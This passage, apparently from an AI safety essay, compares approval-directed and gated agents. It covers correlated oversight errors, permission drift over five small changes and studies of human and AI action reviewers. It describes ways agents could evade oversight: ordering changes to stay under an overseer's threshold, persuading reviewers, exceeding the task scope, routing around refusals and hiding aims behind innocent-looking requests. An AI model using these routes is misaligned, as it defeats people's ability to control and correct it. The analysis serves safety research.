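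Ngo replied that Turner would rate every action with the same goal in mind, so the judgments wouldn't be independent. Even an unlikely shared error can remove most of the protection. In the earlier example, a bad plan needed five independent mistakes to get through, which happened once in 100,000 attempts. If there is also a 2% chance that Hugh holds a false belief that makes all five steps look good, the plan gets through about 2% of the time, and requiring more approvals barely helps.

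Turner also asked why an agent that manipulated its overseer would seek power in particular. Ngo answered, much as in the berry example, that an overseer who approves of useful steps will approve of gaining power. Turner suspected that their real disagreement, which they didn't settle, was about whether a reward could rule out unauthorized ways of gaining power as easily as approval could. He also realized he had been thinking of agents that reason myopically, while Ngo was writing about agents trained myopically.

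Ngo seems right that the judgments share causes, but Hugh can reduce how much they share. If he asks only whether each step will help, one false belief about the goal can lead him to approve all five. He could have one reviewer check only whether the step can be undone, and another check only whether it gives Arthur new access. A false belief about how well the plan will work wouldn't mislead either reviewer, though they would also block some good plans.

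Separate reviewers would help less with Ngo's AI novelist, because Hugh has to imagine the rest of the book, including its propaganda, to score the first paragraph. Ngo argued that if Hugh predicted only that there would be propaganda, he couldn't tell whether the propaganda would help the book sell. Hugh could refuse all propaganda regardless of sales, but Ngo assumed that Hugh can't recognize in advance what will manipulate him. If he could, he wouldn't need myopic training to protect him.

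In a discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky raised a further problem that arises if Arthur usually predicts Hugh's approval instead of asking for it. Suppose the real Hugh would have a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each cycle. "No objection" is the best guess every time, so if Arthur acts on its best guess, it never predicts an objection. But over 100 independent cycles, the real Hugh would object at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Individually reasonable predictions would therefore remove a safeguard that would probably have worked. Arthur could restore some of it by drawing Hugh's answer at random according to its probability, so that the imagined Hugh objects as often as the real one would.

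### Systems built from approval-directed parts

Christiano noted in 2014 that an agent made of approval-directed parts is not the same as an approval-directed agent, even if Hugh oversees every part. Suppose one part of Arthur books Hugh's flights and another books his hotels. Hugh gives the highest score to the cheap flight, which lands at midnight, and to the hotel beside the conference, where reception closes at ten. Each part books its top-rated option, and Hugh arrives too late to check in. A single approval-directed agent that compared whole trips would have booked an earlier flight.

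Hugh could avoid this by looking at both bookings when he scores each one, but that becomes harder as a plan gains more parts. Approving individual search steps without judging their combined result might let the system find a Go move beyond Hugh's own judgment, but it can also lead to a bad result he didn't expect.

A planning loop is also a composite of this kind, made up of cycles that run one after another. Each cycle may follow Christiano's rule exactly while the cycles together produce an outcome Hugh would never have chosen.

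### Five small changes

Suppose Hugh approves every bill his company pays. Arthur suggests a change to the arrangement each month, and Hugh approves all five:

1. Arthur pays bills under $500 from existing suppliers without asking.
2. Arthur raises the limit to $1,000.
3. Arthur reports its payments weekly instead of daily.
4. Arthur updates a supplier's bank details when the supplier emails new ones.
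5. Arthur adds a new supplier if an existing one runs out of stock.

A stranger with a convincing email could now become a supplier and collect several payments before Hugh heard about it. Hugh would have refused this arrangement if Arthur had proposed it in the first month.

Suppose each change saves Hugh time worth $500 a year and adds 0.8 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $100,000 fraud. The added risk costs him $800 a year on average, so each change loses him $300. But Hugh treats any added risk below one percentage point as zero, so he sees a $500 gain each time and approves. After five changes, he saves $2,500 a year, but the added risk costs him $4,000 a year on average. If Arthur had proposed all five changes at once, Hugh would have noticed the added risk of four percentage points and refused.

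Hugh must have made a mistake somewhere, unless his standards changed. If V is the value of an arrangement to him, P₀ is the original and P₁ to P₅ are the later ones, then

V(P₅) − V(P₀) = [V(P₁) − V(P₀)] + [V(P₂) − V(P₁)] + … + [V(P₅) − V(P₄)]

Five changes that are each an improvement by the same standard can't add up to a loss. This is the reasoning behind Christiano's claim that a coherent overseer's approval of each step carries over to the whole. Hugh went wrong by underestimating the same small downside five times. His standard could also have changed, since someone who was nervous about automatic payments in January may find them normal by May.

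Comparing each plan with the original arrangement, instead of the latest one, would have stopped the drift at the second change. At that point the added risk would have totaled 1.6%, costing $1,600 a year against savings of $1,000. Hugh would need to keep a record of the original and update it when his business really changed.

An approval-directed Arthur can cause this drift without wanting more freedom, by suggesting whatever Hugh will like best each month. A gated Arthur that did want more freedom could size and order the changes so that each stays under 1%.

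### How closely people look at what they approve

How strict a gate is depends on the person or program that operates it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Most single actions are probably harmless, and a user may reject a plan just to get a better one, so the gap doesn't directly measure how carefully users review. It does suggest that people use plan approval to steer the work, which makes plan approval closer to an objective than the usual permission prompt is.

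Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users, but the decline during a session is hard to dismiss.

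If Hugh behaved like these testers, his threshold t would be close to zero and a gated Arthur could do almost anything. An approval-directed Arthur might learn more from the same careless clicks, because it compares scores instead of only needing a yes. If we take the figures at face value, ordinary commands would score about 0.97 and dangerous ones about 0.86, so Arthur would still prefer the ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of people, and the gap is small enough that a modest bias could reverse it.

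Clicks are also poor approval scores because people sometimes approve requests carelessly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About a third of those who answered the questions on permissions said they had become less careful over time, and some interviewees approved requests because they were tired or had a deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. An agent trained on such clicks would partly learn what people let through when they are tired or busy.

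Companies increasingly use a second AI model to approve an agent's actions. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. OpenAI's reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it sees, and Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused 90.3% of constructed cases in which an agent went too far. These models are more reliable reviewers than a tired person, but OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant." The main agent is still trying to finish the task, so it has the same reasons to get past the reviewer as before.

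### How tool-like each loop is

The three signs of a tool-like system are that it keeps to its task, stops when told, and doesn't steer people's requests or judgments. For each of these, the gate and the objective give Arthur different reasons for how to act.

An approval-directed Arthur takes on extra work only if Hugh would rate the plan higher with that work in it. A gated Arthur takes on extra work whenever it helps his outcome and either passes the gate or needs no permission. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects as well. A gate that checks only permissions can't catch this, because the agent went beyond its task but stayed within its permissions.

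Stopping is harder for a gated agent, because a refusal rules out one route but leaves the goal in place. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. An agent told only not to open a password file could still get the password another way, so the user could instead tell it to do nothing that needs the password.

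Users often want an agent to carry on after a refusal. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer refused seven of 720 requests. The agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Anthropic tells its agent not to work around a refusal, and brings in a human after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. This limit helps only if the reviewer recognizes each new attempt. An approval-directed Arthur needs no such limit if Hugh rates stopping highest, though Arthur can still misjudge him, as with the medical records.

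Neither loop removes the incentive to influence Hugh's judgment. An approval-directed Arthur that chooses actions by the score Hugh actually enters has a reason to make today's plan look good. A gated Arthur does too, and if it cares about results beyond the current cycle, it also has a reason to make Hugh more likely to approve next month's request. Anthropic's engineers guard against persuasion by hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewing model, which sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. They found that the reviewer was better at catching overstepping this way than when it could also read the agent's messages and the results of its actions.

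A reviewer that sees only actions is harder to persuade, but it can still approve a harmless-looking step in a harmful plan. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against an agent with a hidden aim, which could send innocent-looking requests or do damage where it needs no permission.
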